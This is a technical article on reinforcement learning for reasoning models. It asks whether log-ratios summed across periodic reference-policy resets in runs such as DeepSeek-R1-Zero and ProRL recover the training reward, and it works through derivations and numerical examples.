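# Adding up log-ratios across reference-policy resets in long reasoning RL

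## Reference policies, log-ratios and the objective they can reveal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model writes several responses to each problem, the program scores them, and a weight update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Laboratories use this method to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Many recipes also penalize the model for drifting away from the reference policy, a frozen earlier copy of itself. In long runs, some recipes periodically replace the reference policy with a frozen copy of the current model. Each replacement is called a reset, and the training between two resets is called a segment.

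DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, which divides the run into 26 segments (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) also resets its reference policy, but at points the engineers chose while watching the run (*Scaling Up RL*, 2025).

Suppose someone has the first and last models of such a run and wants to work out what the training rewarded. For one segment, if training reached its optimum, an exact formula gives the reward from the change in each response's probability. Over many segments, these changes add up exactly to the change between the first model and the last. It is an open question whether the total still represents an objective that the run as a whole trained the model to pursue. No paper appears to address this question directly for ProRL, so the arguments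 on either side have to come from theorems and experiments published for other purposes.

### The penalty for drifting

A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token.

A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores the response, and it is verifiable when a program computes it. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran code against tests, and added a second score for putting the reasoning between the right tags. NVIDIA scored mathematics answers 1 or 0 and code by the fraction of tests passed. Both companies preferred such rules to a learned reward model, which is a neural network that grades responses, because a policy under heavy training tends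 to exploit the network's flaws.

To compare two models a and b on one response, take the log-ratio

log π_b(y|x) − log π_a(y|x).

With natural logarithms, a log-ratio of 0.7 means that b makes the response about twice as likely as a does, and a negative value means that b makes it less likely. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over many responses. In the penalty used here, the responses are sampled from the trained policy, so KL(π‖π_ref) measures how much more likely the trained policy makes its own typical responses than the reference policy does. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

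With these pieces the standard objective for one prompt is to choose the policy π that maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

the expected reward minus β times the drift. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, treat its inverse as an inverse temperature, on the model of statistical physics: at a high β the best policy stays close to the reference, and as β falls towards zero it piles its probability onto the responses with the highest reward. Some teams do without the penalty altogether. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the field, list OLMo 3 and Magistral among the recent models whose recipes drop it. For those runs log-ratios still exist, but there is no β with which to convert them into rewards.

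DeepSeek-R1-Zero and ProRL both pursue this objective through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage A_i, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 responses out of 16 are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58 (own arithmetic). The update then raises

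(1/G) Σ_i [ min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i ) − β D_i ],

where ρ_i = π_θ(y_i|x)/π_old(y_i|x) compares the policy under training, π_θ, with the slightly older version π_old that wrote the responses, and D_i estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy. The clip function holds ρ_i between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε at 0.2, a good response earns nothing further once it has become 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model wrote it, and a bad one stops counting once its probability has fallen to 0.8 of what it was. This keeps a single batch of samples from moving the policy very far.

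The formula contains two older copies of the model, π_old and π_ref. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, each round of sampling supplied data for 16 updates, so π_old changed every 16 steps, while π_ref stayed fixed for 400. Only π_ref matters for the penalty and for what follows. Wang and colleagues explain that earlier methods using PPO (proximal policy optimization, GRPO's predecessor) subtracted the penalty from the reward token by token before computing advantages. GRPO instead computes advantages from the raw rewards and adds the penalty as a separate, unclipped term. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, already included an iterative version that resets the reference by copying the current policy into it at the start of every outer round.

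### From a trained policy back to its reward

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, and a few lines are enough to derive it. Fix a prompt, and assume that the reference policy gives every possible response some probability, however small. Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by whatever constant makes the results sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ).

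Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Now put the right-hand side in place of r in the objective. The reference terms cancel, and for any policy π at all the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It is called the Gibbs solution, and Z(x) is its normaliser. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states this result as a lemma and calls it classical. Any other policy falls short of the optimal value by exactly β times the KL divergence between that policy and π*. When β is small, a policy can therefore score close to the maximum and still be some way from π*. π* is the optimum over all distributions, and a neural network with a fixed architecture may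 be unable to represent it.

The second of these equations is the inversion on which everything later depends. If a policy is the Gibbs solution for its reference, then β times its log-ratio equals the reward, up to the term β log Z(x). That term is awkward, because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response with the very reward that one is trying to discover. For two responses to the same prompt the difficulty disappears. Both carry the same Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

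r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β [ log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ].

The prompt-specific terms in the log-ratios don't cancel across prompts, and the error can be large. In an invented example, β is 1, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. The reference policy answers a hard prompt correctly 20% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time. The table gives the log-ratios at the exact optimum.

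| | Correct (reward 1) | Wrong (reward 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 0.70 | −0.30 | 1 |
| Easy prompt | 0.07 | −0.93 | 1 |

The difference within each row recovers the reward gap exactly, but comparing values down a column is misleading. A correct answer to the easy prompt shows almost no change because the reference policy already gave correct answers most of the probability. Training did not put ten times as much weight on the hard problem, even though its value is 0.70 and the easy prompt's is 0.07.

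Adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward multiplies each exp(r/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, so the Gibbs solution doesn't change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards that differ in this way produce the same optimal policy. Log-ratios can therefore reveal at most how a reward compares responses to the same prompt, however much computing power is available.

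Rafailov and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", are also the reason people call the log-ratio an implicit reward. They wanted to train models on human judgements of which of two responses is better, without first fitting a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. Such judgements are usually modelled with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. When they substituted the inverted formula for the rewards, the normaliser cancelled, leaving an ordinary classification loss on the policy's own log-ratios.

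Direct preference optimisation trains the log-ratios to rank responses as the human judges did. With verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward, the algorithm uses it to raise or lower the probabilities of responses, and the log-ratio is a by-product that isn't fitted to any target. It equals the reward, up to the normaliser, only if training reached the Gibbs solution. That is a substantial assumption for GRPO, which replaces the reward with a normalised advantage and clips its updates.

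There is a way to check it when the reward is known. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, start from the observation that at the optimum the quantity

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

has the same value for every response to a given prompt. If it varies from one response to another, the policy is not the Gibbs solution. They turn the variation within a group of sampled responses into a loss and train models by reducing it, but the same quantity also serves as a diagnostic for models that someone trained in another way.

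### The sum over segments

Let π_0 be the original model and π_k the model at the end of segment k. Each reset makes the latest model the new reference, so segment k starts from π_{k−1}, and its own log-ratio is log(π_k/π_{k−1}). For a run of K segments, and for any response to any prompt,

log( π_K(y|x)/π_0(y|x) ) = Σ_k log( π_k(y|x)/π_{k−1}(y|x) ), with k running from 1 to K.

The proof is to write out the sum. Each intermediate model's log-probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last models' log-probabilities remain.

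This identity holds for any sequence of models that give the response nonzero probability. Inserting an unrelated poetry model between the tenth and eleventh saved models of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would leave the sum unchanged. The identity therefore cannot by itself be evidence about training. It does not require that any segment reached its optimum or that the reward stayed the same, and it would hold even if there had been no reward. It does not carry over to KL divergences, because they are averages under different models. If a policy changes in one segment and returns to its starting point in the next, the log-ratios sum to zero on every response, but both segments have a positive KL divergence.

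The disputed claim is that the sum can also be interpreted as a total of rewards. The obvious argument for this applies the inversion to each segment. Each log-ratio is a reward divided by β, plus a constant for the prompt, so summing the log-ratios adds up the rewards. This works under ideal conditions, and Zhang and Zhang prove that T exact rounds with a fixed reward, each at strength β, are equivalent to one round at strength β/T. Real runs may not come near those conditions.

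Settling such a dispute requires a criterion for what counts as meaning something. It isn't enough that some reward exists for which the final model is the optimum, because such a reward always exists. For any positive β, if we define r(x,y) as β log(π_K(y|x)/π_0(y|x)), the formula for the Gibbs solution returns π_K, with Z(x) equal to 1. This holds for any two models that give every response some probability, even if a bug in the training code ruined the final model. Because this reward is computed from the two models, its agreement with them explains nothing.

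The reward therefore has to come from somewhere else. Call the sum interpretable if there is a reward R that someone can state without consulting the log-ratios, such as "1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0", and a known positive number b, such that for all responses to a prompt

b · log( π_K(y|x)/π_0(y|x) ) = R(x,y) − c(x),

where c(x) depends on the prompt alone. In words, the sum ranks the responses to a prompt as the stated reward would, and it does so on a known scale. After a single segment that reached its optimum, b is β and c(x) is β log Z(x). The known scale is there because a bare ranking leaves too much open: it would show that the training favoured one response over another without showing whether by a hair or by the full value of a correct answer. A real model will satisfy the equation only approximately, and the size of the misfit then matters more than a yes or no.

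With a reward of 1 or 0, the criterion requires all correct responses to a prompt to have the same total log-ratio and all wrong ones to share a single lower value. If a short correct solution has become far more likely relative to the original model, while the likelihood of a rambling correct solution to the same problem has barely changed, the verifier's score cannot explain the difference, because both solutions received a 1.

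## How ProRL and other recipes reset the reference policy

The criterion requires a known scale, which depends on β and on how many times a run reset its reference policy. Published recipes differ on both, and the number of resets in ProRL is uncertain.

### ProRL's training run

NVIDIA's engineers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1. According to *Scaling Up RL*, they trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They set β to 0.0001 and the learning rate to 2×10⁻⁶, and usually sampled 16 responses per problem.

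GRPO's clip function normally has the same margin on both sides, but NVIDIA used 0.2 below and 0.4 above. The wider upper margin, which comes from an earlier recipe called DAPO, is meant to let unlikely tokens gain probability. The run took about 16,000 GPU hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly three weeks if all of them ran throughout (own arithmetic).

NVIDIA reports average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The results section of the same document gives slightly different figures, such as 15.7% for mathematics. Part of the logic-puzzle gain comes from learning where to write the answer. The starting model put its answers in a box, but the checker looked for them between tags, so the model failed even easy algebra and arithmetic tasks. A log-ratio between the first and last models would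 include this formatting change along with any improvement in reasoning.

The length of the run is less certain. The introduction to *Scaling Up RL* mentions stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but a later NVIDIA post, *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, reports 2,000 steps for the first version. The second figure fits the hardware better because it would leave about 15 minutes per step. Even 100,000 steps would leave only 18 seconds each, which is very little for generating and scoring a batch of long responses (own arithmetic).

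### Why the engineers reset the reference

NVIDIA chose to keep the penalty in ProRL. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero among the recipes that omit it. NVIDIA's engineers argue that omitting it makes sense for a base model, which has to move far from its starting policy before it can reason at length, but their starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning. They also found that the penalty slowed entropy collapse, in which a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs early in training and stops trying alternatives.

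ProRL kept the KL penalty but reports that, as training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss and the updates shrank. At the start of a segment, the policy and its reference are identical, so the penalty exerts no pull. The penalty pulls harder as the policy moves away from the reference, but the advantages don't grow in the same way because GRPO rescales them within every group.

With β at 0.0001, though, the pull starts out very weak. Differentiating the KL estimator given in *Scaling Up RL* shows that the pull on a sampled token is β(1 − π_ref/π), where π_ref and π are the reference's and the policy's probabilities for that token (own derivation). If training has made the token more likely, the pull never exceeds 0.0001. It reaches the size of a typical advantage, about 1, only when the policy samples a token that it makes about 10,000 times less likely than the reference does.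 This comparison is rough because advantages in a group sum to zero, so they partly cancel on wording that good and bad responses share, while the penalty does not cancel this way. Still, the explanation looks more convincing for sudden spikes in KL divergence than for ordinary drift.

The engineers reset the reference policy when scores on held-out validation problems fell, when improvement levelled off, or when the KL divergence spiked. In one case they extended the first stage of training without changing anything, and the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, but a reset restored progress.

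A hard reset replaces the reference policy, which brings the KL divergence back to zero or close to it, and clears the optimiser's state. It doesn't change the model's weights. ProRL's optimiser, AdamW, uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares to compute each update, so clearing these averages removes the momentum the run has built up. Because a hard reset makes both changes at once, it is unclear from the Codeforces recovery which of them helped.

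Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resetting that has little to do with the size of the loss. They construct a small problem in which the original model gives the best response a reasonable probability. Plain policy-gradient training raises the expected reward but makes the best response exponentially rare, and it then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the best response has become rare. With resets, the penalty can be strong because each segment needs only a small improvement.

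Huang and colleagues prove that resetting the reference policy works for a simplified class of models with fixed features and a single trained layer. They name ProRL and DeepSeek's recipes as practical examples of resetting, but their argument favours a strong penalty, and a β of 0.0001 is a weak one.

Another way to loosen the penalty is to lower β and leave the reference alone. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this with resetting the reference, in training against a learned reward model. In round i, the experimenters divided β by i and kept the first reference. If every round reached its optimum, this schedule and repeated resets would produce the same policy. In the experiment, the falling β beat a constant one but did not match resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset holds the policy near the good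 region it found in the previous round, which a weaker tie to the original model doesn't do.

Some engineers advise against resetting. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about this kind of training, describes runs in which the reward climbs and held-out scores fall while the policy drifts further from its reference. It recommends a β of at least 0.001, ten times ProRL's, and accepts a refresh about every 100 steps only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. If the reference is there to protect the original model's abilities, each refresh weakens that protection, so the collection favors keeping the original reference and raising β or stopping earlier.

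### Which of ProRL's boundaries were resets

NVIDIA divided the training into eight consecutive runs. *Scaling Up RL* identifies only some of the boundaries between them as resets, so the eight runs may not correspond to eight segments.

The clearest case is the start of run 2, where the engineers did a hard reset and kept the same setup. For runs 6 and 7, they report two hard resets "in the process", which could have come at the start of each run or partway through. For the starts of runs 3, 4, 5 and 8, they describe other changes, including to the data and scoring, but don't mention the reference policy. They also say they applied resets throughout training, but that doesn't establish which of these runs started with one.

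Three resets make four segments, so there were at least four. If every boundary between runs was a reset and there were no others, there would be eight (own count). The number of segments doesn't affect the sum of log-ratios, but it does affect how that sum converts into a reward. Under the ideal conditions of the previous section, four segments at β = 0.0001 are equivalent to one round at 0.000025, and eight to one at 0.0000125. The same log-ratio would therefore correspond to twice as large a reward with four segments as with eight (own arithmetic).

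A second ambiguity is that *Scaling Up RL* describes the new reference as "a more recent snapshot" of the policy, which need not be the latest one. If the engineers went back to a snapshot from before the Codeforces scores fell and resumed training from there, the abandoned steps would not be part of the path from the first model to the last. If they replaced only the reference and continued from the latest weights, the next segment would start with a policy that already differed from its reference. The log-ratios between successive references would still add up, but a snapshot taken partway through a segment would differ from the model at the end of that segment.

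### Fixed intervals and iterated references

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reset schedule is much easier to reconstruct. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference policy every 400 steps and set β to 0.001. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), it explains that the policy can move very far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that periodic updates balance exploration against stability. DeepSeek-AI used the same interval and β for the first reinforcement learning stage of the successor model, DeepSeek-R1.

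*DeepSeek-R1* reports that each R1-Zero training step used 32 questions, so a 400-step segment covered 12,800. The full run went through the training questions 1.6 times, so one segment covered about 6% of them (own arithmetic). Most questions therefore received no direct training in most segments. When the log-ratio on a question changed during a segment that didn't include it, the change came from what the model learned on other questions.

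DeepSeek-AI also changed one setting partway through a segment. At step 8,200, halfway between the reference updates at steps 8,000 and 8,400, it raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

NVIDIA's ProRL v2 (technical report, August 2025) adds a schedule to the older triggers. It resets the reference policy every 200 to 500 steps, or earlier if the KL divergence spikes or validation scores stall. Resets no longer clear the optimiser state. Over 3,000 steps, the schedule alone would produce 6 to 15 segments (own arithmetic). The report is inconsistent about which model becomes the reference. One passage names the "current best checkpoint" and another the current policy. These differ exactly when validation scores have fallen, which is one of the occasions for a reset.

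ProRL v2 also computes advantages differently. Like GRPO, it subtracts each group's mean reward, but it then divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch instead of the group's own. Subtracting the mean shifts a prompt's rewards by a constant, which doesn't change the Gibbs solution. Dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation rescales all prompts in the batch equally, whereas GRPO's division gives each prompt a different scale. On this point, ProRL v2 therefore comes closer to the criterion's single known b (own inference).

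The team behind Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, built the reset into the algorithm itself. As Huang and colleagues describe methods of this kind, each iteration takes the latest policy as its reference and fits the log-ratio to the reward by least squares. In the notation used here, it minimises the average of

[ β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − ( r(x,y) − c(x) ) ]²,

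where c(x) is a baseline for the prompt. As in direct preference optimisation, training fits the log-ratio to a target.

However, the fit has a built-in error if c(x) isn't the exact constant β log Z(x). A common substitute is the mean reward. For the hard prompt in the earlier example, the mean reward is 0.20 and the exact constant is 0.30. The gap narrows as β rises.

### References that move at every step

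Researchers working on human preferences tried both abrupt and gradual updates before either version of ProRL. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, modified direct preference optimisation and called the result TR-DPO, for "trust region". Its hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Its soft update works at every step and mixes the two sets of weights:

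new reference weights = α × policy weights + (1 − α) × old reference weights.

Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference policy because the loss flattens as the policy separates preferred from rejected responses. If the policy has also begun to make both kinds of response less likely, the flat loss makes that hard to reverse. A hard update sets all the log-ratios to zero, which makes the loss steep again. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 on a model of 2.8 billion parameters, they found the clearest improvements with α at 0.5 to 0.6 and with τ at 512. These results show that both kinds of update can work for dialogue and summarisation with no verifier, but they don't show how either affects mathematical reasoning.

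Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, applied gradual reference updates to reasoning. EMA stands for exponential moving average, and their reference follows the same mixing rule, with η as the share of the old reference kept at each step. They started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as ProRL and reached 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, against 50.8% for GRPO. They also computed the KL term more accurately, so the gain can't be attributed to the moving reference alone.

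The estimator that DeepSeek-AI and the first ProRL used gives the right value for KL(π‖π_ref) on average, but its gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two models exchanged. The Gibbs solution is optimal for the first penalty but not the second. ProRL v2 uses the k2 estimator, which Zhang and Ba list as having the right gradient but the wrong value. Since only the gradient changes the weights, ProRL v2 again matches the formula better, at least token by token.

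The table sets the schedules side by side. The segment counts are own arithmetic where the sources give none.

| Recipe | When the reference changes | What replaces it | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | When validation scores fall or stall, or KL spikes | A recent snapshot of the policy | At least 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Every 400 steps | The latest policy | 26 |
| ProRL v2 | Every 200–500 steps, or on the older triggers | The current policy or the best checkpoint | 6–15 in 3,000 steps, by timetable alone |
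| Kimi k1.5 | Every iteration | The latest policy | One per iteration |
| TR-DPO, hard update | Every τ steps | The current policy | One per τ steps |
| TR-DPO, soft update | Every step | A mixture of policy and old reference | None |
| EMA Policy Gradient | Every step | A moving average of past weights | None |

The runs in the last two rows have no segments because nothing marks where one would begin or end. Suppose η = 0.99. Each step then replaces 1% of the reference, and the weights from 69 steps ago count half as much as the newest ones. The reference averages weights from the whole run, so it may not match the model at any single step.

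With periodic resets, the pull of the penalty falls to zero at each reset and then builds up again. A moving average produces a steadier pull. In Zhang and Ba's analysis, if the gradient changes slowly and β is small, the reference's lag behind the policy settles at about 1/(1−η) steps' worth of movement, or 100 steps in the example (simplified here from their result). The reference therefore doesn't catch up with the policy as long as training makes progress.

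One could still cut such a run into 400-step pieces and add up the log-ratios, but the reference would change 400 times within each piece. The Gibbs formula requires a single reference policy, so multiplying a piece's log-ratio by β would not convert it into a reward.

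## The case that the sum expresses one objective

With periodic resets, each segment has a single reference policy, so the Gibbs formula can apply to it. If every segment ends exactly at its Gibbs solution, and the reward and β never change, the summed log-ratios equal a known multiple of the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The final model is then also the optimum of a single objective, which combines the same reward with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. The case for interpreting the sum rests on this theorem.

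### How exact segments combine

If segment k ends at the Gibbs solution for the model it started from, then

π_k(y|x) = π_{k−1}(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z_k(x),

where Z_k(x) is that segment's normaliser. Start with this formula for the last model, π_K, and replace π_{K−1} by its own formula, then π_{K−2} by its own, and so on down to π_0. Each replacement brings in another factor exp(r/β) and another normaliser:

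π_K(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp( K r(x,y)/β ) / [ Z_1(x) Z_2(x) ⋯ Z_K(x) ].

The probabilities on the left sum to one, so the product of the normalisers must equal the sum of π_0(y|x) exp(K r(x,y)/β) over all responses. That makes π_K the Gibbs solution for the reference π_0, the reward r and the coefficient β/K. It is therefore the only policy that maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − (β/K) KL(π‖π_0).

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_K and multiplying by β/K gives

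(β/K) log( π_K(y|x)/π_0(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − (β/K) Σ_k log Z_k(x).

The criterion for an interpretable sum requires this equation. The stated reward R is the verifier's score, the scale b is β/K, and the last term depends only on the prompt. The reward and the scale come from the training recipe, not from the two models, so the equation can turn out to be false. For example, with β = 1 and four segments, the total log-ratios of a correct and a wrong response must differ by exactly 4 on every prompt.

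Several recent papers contain the theorem. Zhang and Zhang state that T exact rounds produce a policy proportional to π_0 exp(T r/β). *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result and calls β/K the effective temperature, where K is the number of rounds. Huang and colleagues describe the result as the path that training would follow if it solved every segment perfectly.

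They all use the theorem to explain why resets help training, and none proposes using it to find out what a finished model's training rewarded. Shu and colleagues want to show why fresh samples from an improved policy are more useful than extra passes over old ones. They call the effective temperature "an interpretation" of the sequence of exact solutions and add that it does not define a different objective.

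One objection is that the run never optimised the combined objective. In the last segment, the penalty measured drift from π_{K−1}, and the original model played no part in the calculation. But if the earlier segments were exact, π_{K−1} is just π_0 multiplied by exp((K−1)r/β) and renormalised. Substituting this into the last segment's objective gives, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_{K−1}) = K ( E_π[r] − (β/K) KL(π‖π_0) ) − C(x),

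where C(x) does not depend on π (own derivation). The two objectives therefore rank all policies in the same order, not just the best one. Whoever ran the last segment was optimising the combined objective, even if that segment stopped early.

The same substitution works for every earlier segment. In segment k, the engineers were in effect maximising the reward minus β/k times the drift from the original model. In a run with exact segments, the reward therefore stays the same while the weight of the penalty falls from β to β/2, β/3 and so on, and the final model is the optimum for the last weight. The *Gradient Regularization* experiment compared this falling-β schedule with resets.

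### Three segments in numbers

Suppose the original model answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time. A correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, β is 1, and the run has three exact segments. Zhang and Zhang point out that with such a reward, each exact segment multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β), which is about 2.72 here. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, 1.85 and then 5.02. The table converts them into success rates and adds the log-ratios for each segment (own arithmetic).

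| Segment | Success rate at the end | Log-ratio of a correct response | Log-ratio of a wrong response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.705 | −0.295 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.472 | −0.528 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.251 | −0.749 | 1 |
| Sum | | 1.428 | −1.572 | 3 |

A single segment with β = 1/3 would have multiplied the odds by exp(3), or about 20.1, and reached 0.834 in one step. Multiplying the total difference of 3 by β/K, which is 1/3, recovers the reward gap of 1.

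The log-ratio of a correct response falls from 0.705 in the first segment to 0.251 in the third, although the reward for a correct answer was 1 the whole time. The normaliser accounts for the fall, because by the third segment correct responses already had 65% of the probability and had less room to grow. The smaller log-ratio does not mean that the engineers cared less about correctness as the run went on.

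As it does after a single segment, the normaliser gives correct responses to different prompts different log-ratios. If the original model answers another prompt correctly 80% of the time, the same three segments raise the success rate on that prompt to 98.8%. A correct response then has a total log-ratio of 0.21, compared with 1.43 for the harder prompt. A wrong response has −2.79, so the difference between correct and wrong is again 3.

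Success doesn't rise by equal amounts either. The gains in the table are 20.5, 24.4 and 18.5 percentage points. Shu and colleagues explain this by showing that as K/β rises smoothly, the expected reward under the Gibbs solutions grows at a rate equal to its variance. With a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is largest when half the responses are correct. A slowdown near the end of a run is therefore compatible with a constant objective.

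The success rate can also catch up quickly on prompts that the original model almost never solves. If that model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, ten exact segments at a β of 1 raise the success rate above 50% (own arithmetic).

### When the reward or the penalty changes

The proof doesn't need the segments to be identical. If segment k has its own reward r_k and coefficient β_k, the same multiplication gives

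log( π_K(y|x)/π_0(y|x) ) = Σ_k r_k(x,y)/β_k − Σ_k log Z_k(x).

When only β changes, the scale b is 1 divided by the sum of 1/β_k over the segments. For two segments with β = 1 and one with β = 0.5, the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so b is 1/4.

When the reward also changes, the sum combines the rewards, giving more weight to segments with a weaker penalty. Suppose engineers first reward accuracy alone with β at 1, then halve β and add a bonus of 0.2 for correct formatting. The total is 1 × accuracy + 2 × (accuracy + 0.2 × formatting), or 3 × accuracy + 0.4 × formatting. One round of training on accuracy plus about 0.13 × formatting, with β at 1/3, would have the same optimum (own arithmetic).

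Neither segment used that combined reward, but anyone with the recipe could have written it down before seeing the final model, so the criterion still holds. The segments' rewards add up to the same total in any order, so exact training would have produced the same final model if the engineers had rewarded formatting first and dropped the bonus later. The recipe determines whether a real run's rewards stay close enough for such a total to be useful.

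The sum can also even out accidental differences between rewards. Suppose the engineers want to reward r throughout, but each segment uses a slightly different version of the checker, and version k adds its own error e_k to the score. With a constant β, the total log-ratio is

(K/β) × ( r + the average of the e_k ) − a constant for the prompt.

Each new reference carries forward what the model learned from earlier rewards, so the final policy reflects the average of all the rewards, not just the latest version. If the errors in those rewards are independent and centred on zero, they partly cancel. With 25 segments, the averaged error is typically a fifth as large as the error in one segment (own derivation). *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno et al., 2020) analyses this kind of averaging in reinforcement learning with KL regularisation. Averaging does not reduce an error that every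 version of the checker shares, so if all of them accept the same wrong answer, the sum counts it as correct.

### The same argument for individual tokens

The total log-ratio for a run is a sum over tokens as well as segments. For one exact segment, the individual token terms have a meaning too. Zhang proves this in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, using a quantity called the soft value. Let s be the prompt together with the tokens written so far. Its soft value is

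F(s) = β log E_{π_ref}[ exp(r/β) | s ],

where the expectation covers all the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. This is a kind of average of the final reward that gives extra weight to the best endings, and the extra weight grows as β falls. Once the response is complete, F is simply its reward.

Writing another token a changes the soft value from F(s) to F(sa), where sa is the text with a added. Zhang shows that if training reached the Gibbs solution, then

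β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = F(sa) − F(s).

The difference on the right is called the soft advantage. It is positive when the token improves the response's prospects and negative when the token harms them. The soft advantages of all the tokens in a response sum to the final reward minus the soft value of the bare prompt, which is the response-level formula.

This extends to K exact segments with one reward. In segment k, the expectation is over the endings that π_{k−1} would write, and π_{k−1} is itself a reweighted version of π_0. Writing F_k for the soft value in that segment,

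exp( F_k(s)/β ) = E_{π_0}[ exp(k r/β) | s ] / E_{π_0}[ exp((k−1) r/β) | s ].

When one multiplies these fractions for k from 1 to K, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only E_{π_0}[ exp(K r/β) | s ]. The soft values therefore add up to K times a single soft value, which uses the original model as its reference and β/K as its coefficient. Call this F̄(s). Then

(β/K) log( π_K(a|s)/π_0(a|s) ) = F̄(sa) − F̄(s),

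so the summed log-ratio of each token, times β/K, is its soft advantage relative to the original model (own derivation).

In the earlier example of a prompt with a 20% success rate, suppose the first token commits the model to one of two methods. The original model picks the good method 20% of the time and then succeeds half the time. It picks the poor method 80% of the time and then succeeds one time in eight, so its overall success rate is still 20%. After three exact segments with β at 1, the first token has a total log-ratio of 0.78 for the good method and −0.35 for the poor one, so the model picks the good method 44% of the time (own arithmetic).

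All correct responses still have the same total log-ratio of 1.43. In a correct solution by the poor method, the first token contributes −0.35 and the later tokens contribute 1.78. The verifier gave correct solutions by either method a 1, but the token log-ratios show which choice made success less likely. If real training came close enough to these conditions, one could use the token log-ratios to find the decisive steps in a long chain of reasoning without scoring individual steps.

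The soft advantage differs from the usual textbook advantage, which is the change in expected reward if the model goes on writing as it does now. For the good method, the ordinary advantage under the original model is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while the soft advantage at β/K is 0.26. Zhang points out that reweighting each token by its ordinary advantage generally gives a different policy, because it leaves out the KL penalty on later tokens. He also cautions that his theorem describes an exact fit, not what training a neural network will produce.

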